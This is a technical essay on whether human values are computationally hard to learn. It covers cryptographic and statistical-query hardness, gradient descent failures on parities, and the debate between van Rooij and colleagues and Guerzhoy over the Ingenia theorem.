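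The converse has a short explanation. Take a class of functions $f_k$ with a distribution over $k$ and a distribution over instances, both easy to sample. Define a function that takes $k$ and $m$ instances and outputs the same instances with their labels:

$$F(k, x_1, \dots, x_m) = (x_1, \dots, x_m, f_k(x_1), \dots, f_k(x_m)).$$

$F$ is easy to compute. Inverting it means finding some $k'$ that agrees with all the labels. If $m$ is large enough, the bound on sample size guarantees that almost any such $k'$ will also predict new labels well, so an efficient algorithm for inverting $F$ would also be an efficient learner. Therefore, if every efficient learner fails on a noticeable fraction of keys, $F$ is hard to invert at least that often, and a standard construction strengthens it into a proper one-way function.

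Anyone who claims that typical human values are computationally hard to learn is also making a claim about cryptography. If a computer could feasibly simulate the processes that produce people's values and the situations they judge, and those values were still hard to learn on average, then people's values could serve as secret keys. Nobody designed human values to keep secrets, which is some reason to doubt that they would be suitable. This isn't a proof, because natural processes can be hard to reverse, and simulating evolution or a human upbringing may be far from feasible.

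The weaker claim that a class is hard to learn in the PAC sense avoids this commitment. It requires only that each efficient learner fail on some concept and distribution. Applebaum and colleagues point out that different learners may fail on different concepts and distributions, and that these distributions may be impossible to sample efficiently. This kind of hardness need not produce any cryptography, but it also doesn't imply that a learner would fail on an ordinary person's values or on the situations people ordinarily face.

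Researchers have been making both links more precise. In *On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption*, Liu, Mazor and Pass (2024) extended learning with errors from linear functions to all efficiently computable ones, and gave the learner the code that generates the examples. They showed that if a version of this problem is hard, then public-key encryption is possible, which seems to need more than one-way functions.

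In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) studied how well an efficient algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest program that predicts almost all the labels in a data set. They measure difficulty by a number $\ell$, roughly the amount of outside help a program needs to sample the examples. One-way functions exist if and only if it is hard on average to estimate the length to within a factor of some constant times $\ell$. NP is hard on average if and only if it is hard on average to estimate the length to within a slightly smaller factor, $\ell^{1-o(1)}$, where the $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero as $\ell$ grows.

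Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world between these two conditions, in which NP is hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. People there could neither solve typical hard problems nor use cryptography to keep secrets, but they could learn efficiently in many average-case settings. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore also call it Learnabilica. Closing the gap between the two factors would rule out Pessiland, and the average-case hardness of NP would be enough to make learning hard. Hirahara and Nanashima caution that this will take new ideas, because the NP-hardness result behind their theorem is already close to the best possible.

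## What training by gradient descent cannot learn

Cryptographic hardness rules out every efficient algorithm. Developers train reward models with one family of algorithms, gradient descent, which can also fail on concepts that a different efficient algorithm learns almost instantly. The standard example is parity, where the label depends on whether the number of features present from a secret subset is odd or even. With 100 features, each present in a random half of all situations, 110 correctly labelled examples give equations that determine the secret subset with probability above 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination solves them in about a million elementary steps.

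A neural network computes a function $p_w(x)$ that depends on its weights $w$. Gradient descent measures how badly the network predicts the labels in a batch of examples (the loss). It then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a new random batch at each step.

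Let the labels be $y = \pm 1$ and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(p_w(x)-y)^2$. The average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_w(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)] - \mathbb{E}[y\,\nabla p_w(x)].$$

Only the second term involves the labels. It measures how strongly they correlate with the changes in the network's output that small weight changes would cause. If the concept is uncorrelated with all of those output changes, the average step is the same as with random labels.

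### Learning from averages

Kearns's statistical query model, from the 1990s, describes this kind of learning. The learner has no access to individual examples. It submits a function $q(x,y)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$, and receives some number $v$ that is close to the average of that function:

$$|v - \mathbb{E}[q(x,y)]| \leq \tau.$$

The tolerance $\tau$ represents sampling error and rounding. The answer to a query can be any value within $\tau$ of the true average, including the one least useful to the learner. Each entry of a gradient is an average of this type, so a concept class that is hard for statistical queries is also hard for gradient methods, as *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) notes.

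When labels take only two values, any query splits into a part that depends only on the situation $x$ and a part of the form $y \cdot g(x)$. If the distribution of situations is known, the learner can compute the first part without a query, so the answers only give it the correlations between the labels and functions $g$ of its choice.

For parities, these correlations are almost always useless. Code each feature as $+1$ or $-1$, so that the parity on a subset $S$ is the product $\chi_S(x)$ of the features in $S$. For two different subsets, $\chi_S \chi_{S'}$ is the parity on the features that belong to exactly one of them, and that is $+1$ as often as $-1$. Any two parities are therefore uncorrelated, like perpendicular vectors, and a single function cannot point along many perpendicular directions at once:

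$$\sum_S \left(\mathbb{E}[g(x)\chi_S(x)]\right)^2 \leq \mathbb{E}[g(x)^2] \leq 1.$$

At most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a correlation larger than $\tau$ with $g$. Zero is an acceptable answer for all the others. If the learner keeps receiving zeros, each query eliminates at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates, so finding one parity among $N$ takes about $N\tau^2$ queries. With 100 features and no restriction on the subset, $N$ is $2^{100}$, so a tolerance of 0.01 requires about $10^{26}$ queries.

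Gaussian elimination avoids this bound because it works on individual examples. It cancels a feature by adding one example's equation to another's, which it can't do once many examples have been averaged together.

### Ten features out of a hundred

The problem remains even when the concept depends on only a few features. If the designer knows that exactly ten of the 100 features matter, there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ possible subsets. Specifying the right one takes 44 bits, and 51 random examples are enough to identify it with 99% confidence. But an average over 10,000 examples has an error of about 0.01, and at that tolerance the bound is about 1.7 billion queries.

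A network with a million weights makes a million queries per step, so the bound alone would allow it to succeed in about 1,700 steps, but only if its weights tested a million different groups of candidates at each step. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) studies this tradeoff between network size and gradient precision. It describes a network that can identify any parity on $k$ features from a single, fairly imprecise gradient, but the network needs a separate part for every set of $k-1$ features, or about 19 trillion hidden units in this example. If the gradient is precise enough, a single neuron can identify the parity.

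Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, derived the barrier from the gradient itself. Let $H$ be a set of mutually uncorrelated concepts, and let $F_h(w)$ be the average loss when the true concept is $h$. If $h$ is drawn at random from $H$, the gradient varies from one concept to another by very little:

$$\mathbb{E}_h\left\|\nabla F_h(w) - \mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla F_{h'}(w)\right\|^2 \leq \frac{G(w)^2}{|H|}.$$

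Here $G(w)^2$ bounds the average squared length of $\nabla p_w(x)$. For the squared loss, the proof uses the same inequality as before. The only part of the gradient that depends on $h$ is $\mathbb{E}[h(x)\nabla p_w(x)]$, which contains, for each weight, the correlation between $h$ and the derivative of $p_w$ with respect to that weight. For each weight, the sum of the squared correlations over all concepts in $H$ is at most the average square of that derivative. Dividing by $|H|$ gives the average over concepts, and summing over the weights gives the bound.

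If the concept uses ten features out of 100, the part of the gradient that depends on the concept is typically at most $G$ divided by 4.2 million. The sampling noise in an average over $B$ examples is about $G/\sqrt{B}$, so for a typical weight, each step needs around 17 trillion examples to reduce the noise to the size of that part. Gradient descent is then no better than trying every subset of ten features. The bound holds for every architecture, whatever its width or depth.

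Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on parities over random subsets of $d$ bits. The networks had one hidden layer of $10d$ rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), enough to represent any of these parities. Accuracy fell as $d$ grew, and at around 30 bits it did not rise above chance within a reasonable training time, though 40 examples would have been enough for Gaussian elimination to find the subset. The difficulty comes from not knowing the subset, since a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits. A similar difficulty arises with features that are not yes-or-no. They cite a result by Shamir that the gradient is almost as uninformative when the label is a periodic function, such as a sine wave, of a weighted sum of smoothly distributed numbers.

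### Networks built to run other algorithms

These bounds apply to average gradients with a small error. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that these bounds don't prove SGD fails. The gradient on a single example can reveal that example, and a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the parity from a list of such gradients.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, turned this objection into a theorem. If any efficient algorithm learns a class of functions from examples, then SGD on a network of polynomial size can learn it almost as accurately in a polynomial number of steps. The designer sets the network's initial weights without knowing the target, and the network then trains on one example at a time. In effect, the network runs the other learning algorithm, using some of its weights as memory that the gradient steps write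 to. The construction tolerates noise in the updates as long as the noise shrinks polynomially with the size of the problem.

By contrast, Abbe and Sandon proved that if each step uses the exact average gradient plus exponentially small random noise, no network of polynomial size learns parities noticeably better than chance in fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps, whatever its starting weights. The labels in this result are all correct, and Gaussian elimination would be unaffected even if an exponentially small fraction of them were wrong.

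In practice, training uses batch sizes between these extremes. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows where the power of SGD changes. Let $b$ be the batch size and $\rho$ the precision to which the computer rounds each gradient entry. If $b\rho < 1/8$, SGD on a suitable network can simulate any learner that uses examples. If $b\rho^2$ is much larger than $\log n$, which roughly means that the rounding is coarser than the sampling error, SGD can do no more than a learner that uses statistical queries.

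The simulation works by recovering single examples from averages. In a batch of $b$ examples, the fraction that has some property is a multiple of $1/b$, so an answer accurate to within $1/(2b)$ gives an exact count. The procedure counts how many examples in a batch begin with a certain string of bits, then lengthens the string, with a fresh batch each time, until only one example matches. It then reads the remaining bits of that example and passes the example to the algorithm that the network is simulating.

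A batch of 1,000 examples needs only 13 bits of precision for this, and a batch of a million needs 23. Precision is a fairly minor obstacle, although Abbe and colleagues remark that developers often train with only a few bits. The starting weights are a bigger obstacle, because nobody begins ordinary training with Gaussian elimination written into the network, and a developer who knew which algorithm was needed could run it directly. Abbe and Sandon say much the same, and present their theorem mainly as proof that negative results about deep learning need extra assumptions.

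Random starting weights may be such an assumption. They treat all features alike, so a network that fails on a randomly chosen subset of features also fails on a typical fixed one. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from random weights fails, even with noiseless gradients, whenever the target's average squared correlation with the untrained network shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial. Nobody has proved this in general.

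The simulation also requires an efficient learning algorithm to simulate. None exists for pseudorandom functions if cryptography is secure, and none is known for parities with noisy labels. Noisy labels are closer than clean ones to what human raters would provide.

### Experiments on sparse parities

The theory does not rule out networks learning parities on a few features, because $n^k$ candidates are manageable when $k$ is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested how close ordinary training comes to that limit. They trained fifteen kinds of small network, from single neurons to two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units, on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. They also varied the loss function, the type of random initialisation and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024.

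In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs at some learning rate reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps. Small transformers, the architecture behind language models, also succeeded, but they needed batches of at least 16. On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, as the statistical query bound suggests.

In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. The networks were making progress before the rise, but it did not show up in their accuracy. A random search could also produce a sudden rise, but it would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million runs did.

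A single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1 shows how gradient descent can detect which $k$ features form the set $S$ in a parity $\chi_S$. The gradient for weight $i$ is, up to sign, the average of $\chi_S(x)\,x_i$ over the inputs where at least half the features are $+1$. Multiplying by $x_i$ leaves a parity on $k-1$ features if feature $i$ belongs to $S$, and a parity on $k+1$ features otherwise. The majority function, which selects these inputs, correlates slightly more with the smaller parity, so the gradients for the relevant weights are slightly larger. The gap is about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes about $n^{k-1}$ examples. Each additional feature in the parity multiplies the number of examples needed by roughly $n$.

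So SGD does better than blind guessing on these problems but is still subject to the barrier. The hardest task in the main experiments, four bits out of 30, has 27,405 candidate subsets, compared with 17 trillion for ten out of 100. Barak and colleagues also found that the exponent got worse as $n$ grew, and that beyond a certain width, larger networks did not learn any faster.

### Learning in stages

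Most functions of ten features are easier than a parity because parts of them are visible separately. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four features:

$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 \quad\text{and}\quad z_1z_2z_3z_4.$$

The first function is called a staircase. Its label correlates directly with $z_1$, so the network finds that feature first. Once the network responds to $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ makes $z_2$ easy to find, and so on. The second function, the product of all four features, has no such starting point, so the network has to find them all at once. If the four are hidden among $d$ features, learning the staircase takes about $d$ steps and learning the product takes about $d^3$. For $d = 100$, that is roughly a hundred steps compared with a million.

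They call their measure of this difference the leap. Any function of $\pm 1$ features is a weighted sum of parities. The leap is the largest number of new features that any one term introduces when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase, 4 for the product, and also 4 for $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6z_7$, whose last term introduces four features.

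Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, apart from rare degenerate cases, SGD learns a function with leap $L$ in about $d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps, provided the number of relevant features stays fixed as $d$ grows. They proved a version for two-layer networks learning certain functions of Gaussian inputs, with some technical changes to SGD. They also trained a network with 300 hidden units on a sum of four products with 1, 5, 9 and 14 features. The loss fell in four drops, each after a plateau whose length depended on how many features were new.

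By this measure, a checklist is easy to learn. A ten-item checklist written as a sum of parities has a term for every subset of its items, including each item alone, so its leap is 1.

The leap can understate how hard a function is to learn when many features matter. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a function that contains each of $d$ features as a separate term, plus a parity on half of them. No term introduces more than one new feature, so the leap is 1. But the single-feature terms don't indicate which half the parity uses, so the parity remains as hard to learn as any other parity on $d/2$ features.

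It can also make a problem look harder than it is, because it only covers correlations with the labels as given. If the labels are graded, a learner can square or otherwise transform them before averaging. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) gives an example with a polynomial that depends on a few hidden directions. A learner that only uses correlations with the original labels needs at least about $d^{p/2}$ examples, where $p$ is the degree of the lowest informative term, but about $d$ examples are enough after a suitable transformation. *The Generative Leap* (2025) accounts for all such transformations with a new exponent $k^*$. For Gaussian inputs with a few relevant directions, statistical query methods need about $d^{k^*/2}$ examples when $k^*$ is at least 2. SGD can get some of the same benefit by reusing examples.

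Transforming the labels doesn't help with yes-or-no judgements, because any function of a two-valued label is just that label shifted and rescaled. Parities therefore remain as hard to learn as before. Ratings on a scale might reveal structure that yes-or-no judgements don't.

Three papers from 2026 describe the stages in more detail. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* studies a target that is the sum of two neurons. Training first finds the direction midway between them, and only later the direction that separates them, which has a leap of 2. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* finds the same order in a more general setting, where the network learns the easy directions in a few gradient steps and the hard ones later, through the curvature of the loss. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, the data have several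 levels, each built from the one below by fixed rules, and a deep network trained one layer at a time learns one level per layer. If human concepts are built up this way, and each level is visible in the labels once the network has learned the one below, they could be complicated and still easy to learn.

### Small networks as targets

The hard targets so far are parities, which few people would expect to find in human judgement. But gradient descent also fails to learn some functions that small neural networks can compute. Klivans and Sherstov's theorem already establishes this for networks with one hidden layer, though its hard inputs are ciphertexts. Later results use inputs from the standard Gaussian distribution, which was not chosen to make learning difficult.

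The first of these results, from 2020, applied only to statistical queries and left open whether another algorithm could succeed where gradient descent fails, as Gaussian elimination does for parities. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption and with a little noise, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a neuron whose output rises and falls like a wave along one hidden direction. Rapid waves in different directions are almost uncorrelated, much like parities on different subsets. A sum of many ReLUs can approximate such a wave, and *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proved the corresponding result for ReLU networks of polynomial size, with Gaussian inputs and polynomially small Gaussian noise.

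Replacing gradient descent with a better algorithm would not help with these targets. The theorems rely on networks whose weights encode a cryptographic problem and whose number of hidden units grows with the number of inputs. They do not show that a typical small network is hard to learn, and the sum of two neurons described above is not hard to learn.

### Partial credit

Gradient descent can learn a concept only if a network that has captured part of it predicts the labels slightly better than one that has captured none of it. Otherwise, the gradient gives no useful direction for improvement. Parities, whose labels depend on whether an even or odd number of the relevant features are present, don't meet this condition. Someone who correctly guesses nine of the ten relevant features but gets the tenth wrong predicts the labels no better than a coin toss.

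The obstacle is that training can fail to detect a downhill path even when one exists. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that, among solutions of minimum norm, a model that can represent the parity of $n$ bits has no false minima in which training could get stuck. A downhill path always exists, but from some partly trained states every such path has order at least $n/2$, which roughly means that it starts out so flat that the slope and curvature give no sign of it.

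Abbe and Sandon measure the lack of partial credit in a class of concepts by its cross-predictability, which is the average squared correlation, over situations, between two concepts drawn at random from the class. For parities of ten features out of 100, it is about one in 17 trillion. They proved that gradient descent with full averages and slight noise fails on any class whose cross-predictability falls faster than every inverse polynomial as the number of features grows.

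Human values as a whole do not seem to form such a class. Two people chosen at random agree about most everyday cases, so learning one person's judgements helps a great deal in predicting another's. The theorem could still apply to the differences between people that remain after training has captured what they share, if those differences depended on many features jointly and no smaller set of those features correlated with the labels.

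The distribution of situations matters just as much. All the parity results above assume that each feature is present exactly half the time. If each is instead present 90% of the time, independently of the others, each of the ten relevant features has a correlation of about 0.08 with the label, irrelevant features have none, and a few thousand examples are enough to identify the whole subset. If each feature is present 60% of the time, the correlation drops to about one in two million and the problem is practically as hard as before. Barak and colleagues mention several results in which networks learn parities efficiently because the inputs are not uniform. Real situations are rarely so balanced, so a concept that is hard for gradient descent in theory may be easy on the cases people judge. A developer could also make a concept harder to learn by choosing training cases in which each feature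 is present half the time.

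## The view that human values are computationally intractable to learn

Hardness theorems are about classes of functions, so they apply to human values only if the values a designer must allow for form a hard class. There is a reasonable case that they do. A designer trains a reward model because they do not know beforehand exactly what people value. The process that produces a person's judgements is very complicated, and if it is a computation at all, it is probably at least as rich as a small threshold circuit. Even quick judgements could be hard to learn, because threshold circuits of constant depth, which reach an answer in a fixed number of steps, are hard to learn if factoring is hard. On this view, no training method can be guaranteed to learn what people value.

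Critics of this view mostly accept the hardness theorems for the general class of possible values, but doubt that these results apply to the values humans actually have.

### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious version of the argument. It claims to prove that no feasible procedure can produce a system with human-like cognition by learning from data. The argument covers human behaviour in general, including judgements of value.

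In the thought experiment, an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to train a system that behaves like a person. A situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits and a behaviour $b$ is a string of $m$ bits. She can draw as many pairs $(s,b)$ as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which represents what people do in different situations. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the subset that a person might show in situation $s$. Limited memory restricts her program to at most $K$ bits.

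The problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of length at most $K$ for an algorithm $A$ such that, with probability at least $\delta(n)$ over the random data,

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction $|B_s|/|B|$ is the success rate of choosing a behaviour at random, assumed to be the same in every situation. Both $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ only have to be non-negligible, a very weak requirement which means at least $1/n^d$ for some constant $d$ once $n$ is large. With yes-or-no judgements, situations of 100 bits and $d = 2$, the engineer succeeds if one training run in 10,000 gives a program that is right 50.01% of the time.

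They also assume that the data contain no errors or sampling bias, and they let the engineer use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They grant that cognition is a form of computation, so some program generates the behaviour, and that this program may run quickly. They intend these concessions to make their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a number $k$ and a way to sample pairs $(x,y)$, where $x$ has $n$ bits and $y$ has one. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

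- some efficient program of length at most $k$ always predicts $y$ from $x$;
- no program of length at most $k$, however slow, predicts $y$ with probability above $1/2 + 2^{-n^{c}}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Telling these cases apart is NP-hard by Hirahara's theorem on learning short programs, even though they look easy to distinguish.

Now suppose that some efficient method $\mathbb{M}$ solves AI-by-Learning. Then the following procedure decides Perfect-vs-Chance.

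1. Treat $x$ as the situation and $y$ as the behaviour, set $K = k$, and run $\mathbb{M}$ many times on fresh samples.
2. Test every program that $\mathbb{M}$ returns on further samples, and keep the most accurate one.
3. Answer "perfect" if that program does clearly better than chance, and "chance" if it does not.

If a perfect program exists, each run of $\mathbb{M}$ has a non-negligible probability of returning a program that beats chance, so enough runs will almost certainly return at least one. If no program of length $k$ beats chance, $\mathbb{M}$ cannot return one, because it may not return anything longer than $k$. Suppose, for example, that one run in 100 returns a program that is right 51% of the time. Then 459 runs will include such a program with 99% probability, and about 215,000 fresh examples are enough to tell 51% from 50% for all 459 programs. The numbers of runs and examples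 grow only polynomially as the chance of success and the advantage over guessing shrink, so the procedure is efficient. An efficient $\mathbb{M}$ would therefore give every problem in NP an efficient randomised algorithm, and few computer scientists believe such algorithms exist.

This is the Ingenia theorem. Behaviours in the proof are single bits, so the same reasoning would apply directly to a reward model that learns yes-or-no judgements. If the reasoning is sound, even a barely useful reward model is computationally intractable to learn.

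Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system trained in the next few decades will deviate from human behaviour in exponentially many situations, and that systems appear human-like only because people don't test them rigorously enough. They call such systems decoys.

The hardness result depends on the limit on program length. In Hirahara's data sets, predicting the labels is easy and only the search for a very short program is hard. An engineer allowed a program somewhat longer than the description of a situation would have no trouble predicting the labels. Van Rooij and colleagues remark that Dr. Ingenia can buy more memory, but their reduction works only if she adds little.

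Cryptography can repair this part of the argument. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can learn pseudorandom functions, whatever the length of its program. So very likely no efficient method solves AI-by-Learning on every distribution. The main dispute is whether this is relevant to people.

### Human behaviour as one distribution

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the Ingenia theorem does not prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026.

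He points out that the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning during the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it is the distribution supplied by the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which can be any that an efficient program can sample. A method could learn human behaviour very well but fail on those other distributions. It would then not help decide Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction would disappear.

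The proof works if $\mathbb{M}$ must succeed on every distribution, which is how the appendix to the original paper defines the problem. But then, as Guerzhoy says, the theorem only shows that some efficiently computable functions are not learnable, which Valiant's work already established.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If $s$ is a photograph and $b$ its label, the proof is unchanged, so it would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. Neural networks have classified them successfully since 2012. One could insist that the networks have managed an intractable task, so he adds a trivial one, learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would show that this task is intractable too.

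Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may be practical for trivially simple situations, where $n$ is small. This exception does not explain ImageNet, because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 1.2 million bits.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because it is an instance of SAT, the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a set of constraints. If every constraint in the puzzle involves only two variables, a fast algorithm solves it.

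He also rejects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound for the real task. Dr. Ingenia's clean data make her problem easier than a real engineer's, but having to succeed on every distribution, rather than only on human behaviour, makes it harder. Nobody has shown that her problem is easier overall.

Guerzhoy describes three barriers that a repaired proof would have to overcome. He does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, and none of this shows that it is.

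A reduction showing that human behaviour is hard to learn needs an exact definition of the distribution of that behaviour. Efficient sampling is too weak a condition to define it, since it also allows strings of symbols that no person would produce. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, when people play chess, their moves follow the rules. Someone might argue that the distribution is still close to arbitrary, but that would need its own proof.

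People can carry out algorithms, so some of their behaviour may consist of outputs of functions that are hard to learn, such as cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input in a way that is hard to undo. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They usually need pen and paper, and learning may become easy if the data include the written steps. If the data omit them, the task may be hard for an uninteresting reason. Nobody can predict messages encrypted with a secret one-time pad (a random key as long as the message), but this does not make human behaviour mysterious. He adds that people may only run algorithms for which code already exists, and the training data could include that code.

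A person's choices can be hard to predict even when the values behind them are simple. Suppose a clerk approves a payment only if the order contains a valid secret code. No learner can predict which codes the clerk will accept, but a developer can capture what the clerk values with the rule "approve orders with a valid code" and give the system a way to check codes. An example would support the intractability view only if the part that is hard to learn belonged to the value itself and getting it wrong mattered.

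A learning method that fails on arbitrary functions can still work well on a particular kind of data if its inductive bias suits that data. Convolutional networks do well on photographs because their architecture fits the structure of natural images. A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to show that no method has an inductive bias that suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that a suitable method may not exist, or that people may never find one, but he knows of no proof of either.

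Van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint of a 2026 article, treat the theorem as established and do not mention Guerzhoy's criticism. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. In a footnote, however, they concede that AI systems may be able to predict human performance on well-circumscribed tasks, though they say the theorem shows that these systems cannot do so across all domains.

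This is easier to reconcile with the evidence, since models already predict human choices well on some tasks. However, the theorem does not distinguish between narrow and general tasks, because its situations are strings of bits, which can describe photographs or chess positions just as well as the whole of human life. To exempt narrow tasks, one would have to identify what makes general behaviour different and use that difference in the proof, which brings back the problem of describing human behaviour mathematically.

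It would also matter whether human values themselves are tractable to learn. In the original paper, van Rooij and colleagues argue that modelling cognition piece by piece cannot avoid their result, because assembling the pieces would then solve the intractable problem. Even if that is right, it only shows that either some piece or the assembly is intractable, so values could still be one of the tractable pieces. The researchers reply that capacities such as reasoning and language are already general enough for the theorem to apply to each separately, but this reply again depends on the disputed step from arbitrary distributions to human ones.

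Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, places the dispute among other reasons for doubting that language models will reach human level. He sorts them by what they imply about human-level language:

- no computer can produce it;
- computers could produce it in principle, but not in a feasible time;
- a program could produce it efficiently, but language models cannot learn to do so from a feasible amount of data;
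- language models cannot represent it;
- it is not a computational process at all.

He considers the Ingenia argument a prime example of a claim about learnability. Many other arguments are also about learnability, such as the argument that language models lack a model of the world. Large networks can probably represent such a model, so the question is whether they can learn it.

His category does not separate a shortage of data from a shortage of computation, but the difference matters for the Ingenia argument. If a perfect program of length $K$ exists, a learner with unlimited time needs only a number of examples proportional to $K$. The theorem is about the time it takes to find the program, so collecting more human data would not remove this difficulty.

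### A single finite target

One can also object that asymptotic hardness does not apply to human values at all. "Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how running time grows as problems get larger. But humanity has one fixed set of values, people consider situations of limited size, and any rule that describes their judgements has a fixed length. So there is no growth to measure, and, as Pitt and Valiant pointed out, any single rule is trivially learnable. Strictly speaking, then, "not learnable in polynomial time" cannot be true of one fixed set of values.

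This objection would also imply that a bank's encryption is easy to break. The bank's secret key is a single finite target too, and some short program prints it, but nobody without the key can tell which program that is. For fixed keys like this one, cryptographers estimate how many steps an attack needs, as in the example of the 128-bit key. They call this approach concrete security.

Someone who believes that human values are intractable to learn can claim that, given everything the designer already knows, the best possible method would need something like $2^{100}$ steps to work out the rest of what people value. This claim is meaningful and could be true.

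It takes more than a large amount of uncertainty to make it true, though. Suppose there are 128 yes-or-no facts about a person's values that the designer doesn't know. If each fact has its own visible effect on the person's judgements, the learner can settle them one by one, with 128 easy comparisons. If the facts come in groups of 20 and each group has an effect only as a whole, a group has about a million combinations, and a computer can try them all. The search becomes infeasible only if something like 100 facts have no visible effect until the learner gets nearly all of them right. (Gradient descent runs into trouble much sooner, as the parities on ten features showed.)

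Ciphers are designed to have this property, and people have spent decades trying to break the best ones. There is no comparable evidence that human values have it. Nobody has specified which unknown facts about human values would act together like the bits of a key, so there is no specific claim to test. Concrete security shows that a finite set of values could be infeasible to learn, but it gives no reason to think that human values are.

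Guerzhoy uses evolution to argue against intractability claims in general. Such claims depend on the assumption that P differs from NP. But a physical process on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable when P differs from NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Someone who believes that the mind is physical should therefore hesitate before assuming that P differs from NP in this context.

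This argument works better against the claim that human-level AI is infeasible than against the claim that human values are infeasible to learn. Producing something can be much easier than recovering it from its effects. Anyone can generate an RSA key in a moment, but no one else can work it out from the encrypted messages. Evolution only had to produce organisms with some values, whereas a reward model has to match the particular values people ended up with.

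### Hard to judge and hard to learn

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that advanced AI cannot be controlled, argues for the same view more directly from Valiant's theory. Valiant has pointed out that efficient learning algorithms are known only for fairly simple classes, such as checklists and linear threshold rules, and that most other classes are widely thought to have none. Yampolskiy suggests that human values may be among these other classes because they contradict each other. He believes that ethical evaluation is NP-complete or harder, and suggests that learning human values may be too.

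A class of functions is learnable in Valiant's sense if some algorithm is guaranteed to succeed on every distribution. Recognising objects in photographs has no such guarantee, yet neural networks learn to do it. If human values have no such guarantee either, training might still capture them, but nobody can promise this in advance. That is a serious problem for anyone who needs assurance before deploying a powerful system.

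Whether contradictions make values hard to learn depends on the rule behind the answers and on the pattern of the mistakes, as the examples of checklists and parities showed.

Yampolskiy's comparison with ethical evaluation is also misleading, because learning how someone answers ethical questions need not be hard even when working out the right answers is. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examines how hard it is to work out the answers. He asks what problems a computer would have to solve to follow consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes; deontology, which judges them by rules and duties; and virtue ethics, which starts from character.

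Most of these problems are intractable, and some are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve them. A consequentialist has to compare huge numbers of possible plans, infer what causes what, and act on incomplete information. Stenseke argues that following rules is often no easier. A rule-follower who considers how other people will respond has to solve problems from game theory that are just as hard. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

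He introduces the idea of intractability with the example of a salad bar. Some ingredients taste good separately but terrible together, so finding the best salad means comparing combinations. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take about 34 years.

But a reward model only has to rate the salads it is given, and that may be easy to learn. Suppose that a person's rating is the sum of one number for each of 30 ingredients and one for each pair of ingredients. Then 465 numbers describe the person's taste completely, and linear regression can recover them from ratings of 465 suitably varied salads. Finding the best salad for a taste of this form is still NP-hard in general.

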